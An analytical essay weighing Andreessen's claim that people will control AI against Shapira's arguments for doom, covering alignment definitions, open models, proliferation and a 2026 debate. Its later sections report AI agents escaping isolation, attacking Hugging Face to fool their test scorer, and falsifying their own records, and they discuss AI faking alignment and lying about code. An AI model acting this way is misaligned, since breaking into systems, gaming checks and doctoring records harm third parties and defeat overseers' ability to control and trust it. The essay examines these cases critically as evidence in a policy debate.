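Some of Shapira's posts from this period are hard to reconcile with his complaint. He accused OpenAI of "gaslighting" and called a technology investor a charlatan. Both words imply bad faith, since a charlatan knows that the goods are fake and gaslighting is a deliberate attempt to make people doubt what they can see. The gaslighting thread isn't strictly Bulverism, because it contains an argument about alignment, but Andreessen's section on extinction also contained an argument. To support either accusation, Shapira would need evidence that the people concerned didn't believe what they were saying, not just that they were wrong about AI.

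Shapira doesn't mind alarming people, either. "Fearmongering gets a bad rap," he told Eneasz Brodski of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. Brodski was uneasy because he had seen people find it harder to live their lives once they came to believe in doom. Many others also used alarming language in 2023. Fortune (2023) observed that Andreessen's opponents were using high-flying rhetoric of their own, including talk of "lights-out" for humanity.

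A couple of harsh words are a smaller fault than 500 words on motives and cults in an essay meant to influence lawmakers. But *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* also warns that arguing about who has broken the rules is more fun than arguing about the question itself, and tends to replace it. Spending 36 posts on how Andreessen argued carries that risk, since AI could still be safe even if every charge in the thread is fair.

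## Would people stay in control of AI, as Andreessen says?

Andreessen's case for safety also depends on human control. He writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and repeats the point when he dismisses extinction, but never argues for it. A company such as OpenAI legally owns its models, but whether it controls them depends on what happens when they do something it doesn't want. Jacobs raises this problem in his notes on the essay, writing that nobody designed chatbots to invent court rulings and insist that they were real, but chatbots did it anyway.

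The surviving posts of Shapira's two threads don't cover control, so this section takes his views from a thread he wrote two months before the essay, as well as a podcast episode and a public debate some years after it. These are general arguments, not replies to Andreessen.

### Two meanings of alignment

Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean control of harmful output. He says the people worried about such output renamed the field when they largely took it over, and that those who fear extinction now want to call their own topic "AI notkilleveryoneism". He asks whose values AI is supposed to align with, and answers that a small group of Americans on the coasts wants to impose its own. His history of the field is doubtful, because when he mentions human values, he links to the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extinction.

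Shapira uses "aligned" to describe a powerful system that does what people intend. In a thread of 2 April 2023, he said that OpenAI calls a model aligned when typical users get no immoral answers from it. A model can meet one definition but not the other. A chatbot that tells offensive jokes on request does what its user wants, but it could fail the test Shapira attributes to OpenAI. A polite agent that fakes its results would pass that test, because no user would find its answers immoral, even though it isn't doing what its user wants.

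The two tests also allow very different failure rates. Suppose a model goes wrong in one conversation in a million and has 100 million conversations a day. It would fail 100 times a day. A company could accept that if each failure were an ugly remark, but not if each were an agent doing something irreversible.

Both men distrust the way AI companies talk about alignment, but they draw opposite conclusions. Andreessen expects rules about output to grow into censorship, and wants fewer of them. Shapira thinks such rules are a low standard that a company can meet without knowing what a more capable system would do, and he considers it "insane" to be building more capable ones. Both criticisms could be right. A company might restrict its models' output too much and still be unable to steer them, and relaxing the restrictions wouldn't help it do so.

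Andreessen's question about whose values an AI should follow also raises a problem for Shapira's definition, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants will do so even when the user is a terrorist.

### Law, defence, open source and China

Of the five risks, Andreessen accepts only misuse, and his first remedy is existing law. He says he knows of no proposed harmful use of AI that isn't already a crime, and gives hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon as examples. But criminal law works by deterring and punishing people, so it can do little about an act that no person chose. Punishment after a bioweapon attack also comes too late to prevent the harm.

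He sees the second difficulty, so he also wants to use AI to prevent crimes. He argues that whatever makes AI dangerous in the wrong hands also makes it useful to defenders. People could counter fake videos, for instance, by attaching cryptographic signatures to genuine ones. How well this works will vary by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Defensive AI also has to do what the defenders want, so this remedy assumes that somebody has solved alignment in Shapira's sense.

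The last two remedies, unrestricted open source and victory over China, conflict with each other. Anyone can download an open model, including the Chinese army. Giving models away might help Western AI eventually dominate inside China, as Andreessen hopes, but it would also make the West's lead hard to keep.

His business partner Ben Horowitz made the case for open models again in July 2026, in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He considers them critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate. The argument is serious because outsiders can look for flaws in a model they can inspect, and no single company can cut everyone else off. But a developer can't recall a published model. People would still control the copies in the sense that each has a user, but nobody could stop them all.

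### Horowitz on nuclear proliferation

Shapira had already criticised Horowitz in the Doom Debates episode *Ben Horowitz says nuclear proliferation is GOOD?* (25 October 2024), where he said he was shocked to hear Horowitz defend the spread of nuclear weapons. The episode also covers non-proliferation treaties, escalation, rogue actors, accidents and Horowitz's views on open-source AI.

The usual argument for letting more countries have the bomb is deterrence: nobody attacks a country that can destroy them in return. Andreessen credits nuclear weapons in his essay with helping to prevent a third world war, but that is a point about the bomb's existence and doesn't commit him to wanting more countries to have it. More owners also mean more chances for an accident or a reckless leader. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, independently of the others. The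 chance of at least one war in 50 years is then:

9 owners: 1 − 0.999^(9 × 50) ≈ 36%

50 owners: 1 − 0.999^(50 × 50) ≈ 92%

The numbers are invented. Each owner might become more careful as the number of owners grows, as a believer in deterrence would say, but the total risk would stay the same only if each of the 50 were between five and six times as safe as each of the nine.

AI could have many more owners than nuclear weapons do. Andreessen's own argument against a ban is that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to obtain. If he is right, any danger from adding owners would also be harder to contain. But AI models have far more peaceful uses than warheads, and the comparison leaves out those uses, which are most of the reason for spreading AI.

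Doom Debates asks in the episode's description why anyone would take a16z seriously on AI regulation if it can't appreciate the danger of nuclear proliferation. This is a poor argument, because Horowitz could be wrong about nuclear proliferation and still be right about AI regulation. It also attacks a16z rather than its arguments, and Shapira had complained the year before that Andreessen did the same to his opponents.

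### Three claims at LessOnline

On 6 June 2026, three years to the day after Andreessen's essay came out, Shapira (2026) defended the claims that superintelligence is coming soon, that the first superintelligent systems won't be aligned, and that even aligned ones lead to a lethal equilibrium. He did so at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, where anyone could come on stage to argue with him and audience members raised flags when they wanted the next challenger.

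By "soon" Shapira meant roughly ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. A participant called Igor objected that each advance takes far more electricity than the last, so superintelligence might need more power than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts. The brain's efficiency is good evidence that efficient intelligence is possible, but not that engineers will achieve it by 2036. Shapira said he had no better insight into dates than the people who forecast them for a living.

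For the second claim, Shapira argued that companies judge an AI mainly by its output, as a teacher judges a student by an exam. A student can get an A by spotting clues in the questions or seeing the answers in a mirror. Shapira expects an AI to look aligned in the same way and then behave differently once it is free.

Ishan, another participant, replied that training starts from a blank slate, so the AI has no original wish to kill that it could be hiding. When Anthropic's model Claude lies about code it has written, he said, its developers have accidentally trained it to do that. Shapira answered that living things spread over the Earth because they copied themselves, and he expects intelligent software that copies itself to spread in the same way. Ishan said he saw no evidence for this, and the analogy does leave open how likely anyone is to release such software. But Ishan's own explanation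 counts against Andreessen's claim that people would stay in control, because if developers can accidentally train an AI to lie, they don't fully control what they build, whether or not it is hiding anything.

### Why aligned AI might still be lethal

The third claim bears most directly on the essay because it starts by granting that each AI obeys its owner. Shapira argues roughly as follows:

1. Several owners, at least five and perhaps 5,000, each have a superintelligence that does what they want.
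2. None of them has a decisive advantage, so each tries to get more intelligence and more power before the others do.
3. Nobody knows exactly how strong the others are or how strong they will be next month.
4. One owner comes close to completing a defence that would make it safe from attack. For the others, this is the last chance to strike.
5. All this happens too fast for the rivals to settle into a stable peace, and the human race dies in the fighting.

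In the fourth step, careful owners might end up at war. A shield is defensive, but an owner who has one can attack without fear of retaliation, so rivals have a reason to attack first. Andreessen's plan to use defensive AI against dangerous AI doesn't address this problem.

Shapira thinks a war between rival AI systems could be avoided in two ways. One owner might get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from catching up, or the systems might all be intelligent enough to foresee how destructive a war would be and negotiate a division of the universe instead. He doubts that either will happen in time.

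The first challenger argued that large organisations will always have more computing power than small ones and are more stable on average. Rogue groups might therefore cause mass death, the challenger said, but other superintelligences would stop them before they caused extinction. Shapira replied that the default outcome of any complex transition among many parties is "extremely scary and deadly". His reply restates his claim without explaining why extinction is more likely than a terrible war that some people survive.

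William, who spoke next, thought the many-sided contest would never begin. He said that the leading laboratories were perhaps a month ahead of the next group, and that a superintelligence could use that month to prevent any rival from appearing, which an aligned one would want to do. Shapira agreed that things would look good if an aligned AI improved itself that quickly. Marius then complained that Shapira was assuming there would be several rivals when he needed to show it. When pressed on whether one laboratory would win outright, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

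Marius's objection affects the size of the risk. Suppose that superintelligence arrives and that there is a 50% chance it is aligned, a 50% chance that several rivals then have it, and a 50% chance that their rivalry is lethal. The third claim then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points, to the probability of doom. If we assume there will be several rivals, it adds 25 points. Shapira has some reason to expect rivals, since the description of his interview with Peter Clarke gives his P(Foom), the probability of a sudden runaway improvement, as 10%. But he told William that he tends to think such an improvement "will happen fast", which is hard to reconcile with 10% unless he meant only that it would be fast if it happened.

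Andreessen can't easily use William's argument. He relies on start-ups and open source to stop a few companies from dominating AI, so he is aiming for the world of many owners that Shapira describes. Ishan asked why a leading laboratory would ever give its secrets away, but Andreessen wants open models to compete with the laboratories. William's peacekeeping AI might also, as he suggested, melt everyone else's chips or manipulate politicians. If it answered to one company, most people would have lost control over their future even though the AI obeyed its owner. The first challenger's objection suits Andreessen much better, because it assumes that many people would have AI and that the strongest of them would keep order.

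### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month after the conference, some of OpenAI's agents escaped its control during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They describe what happened between 8 and 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents joined in even though they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

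Andreessen says people will own and control AI. OpenAI owned these agents and the computers they ran on throughout, but it did not always control the agents. Existing law doesn't solve this problem. Breaking into a company's servers is already a crime, but the law couldn't deter the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. A court can still make a company pay for the damage, which gives the company a reason to be careful next time.

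The agents behaved much like Shapira's cheating student. Ishan's explanation fits too, since they were pursuing a good score and showed no sign of a hidden wish to harm people. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. So the break-in supports the claim that developers can't yet rely on agents to do as intended. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, because losing control of some agents for a few days is very different from permanently losing control of the future.

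The evidence on monitoring is mixed. At LessOnline, a participant named Slava predicted that teams of AI agents would be easy to supervise because people and simpler AIs could read the messages between them. The investigators could reconstruct much of the plot from the agents' messages and reasoning. But the agents had also worked on falsifying their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

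### Can institutions contain the failures?

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

Other researchers think society can prepare for failures of this kind without preventing every one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as one of several defences and say that resilience, the most neglected, must become central. Like Andreessen, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but they want serious reform of the institutions that govern AI's use, which he does not. They also argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. An earlier statement of this view, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,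 compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species.

This position depends on failures being small enough to survive and slow enough to learn from, not on Andreessen's claim that people control AI. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence on speed. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that advanced AI agents wrote, which suggests that AI can't yet take over the open-ended research needed to improve itself. They acknowledge that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check. Hacking is often such a task, and attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to change.

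METR's proposal for independent investigations after serious incidents is an example of the institutions they have in mind. Investigators would trace the misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The agents took about a day and a half to go from finding working Hugging Face credentials to running their own code on its servers. Investigations can make another attack less likely, but stopping an attack in progress requires defences that are already in place.
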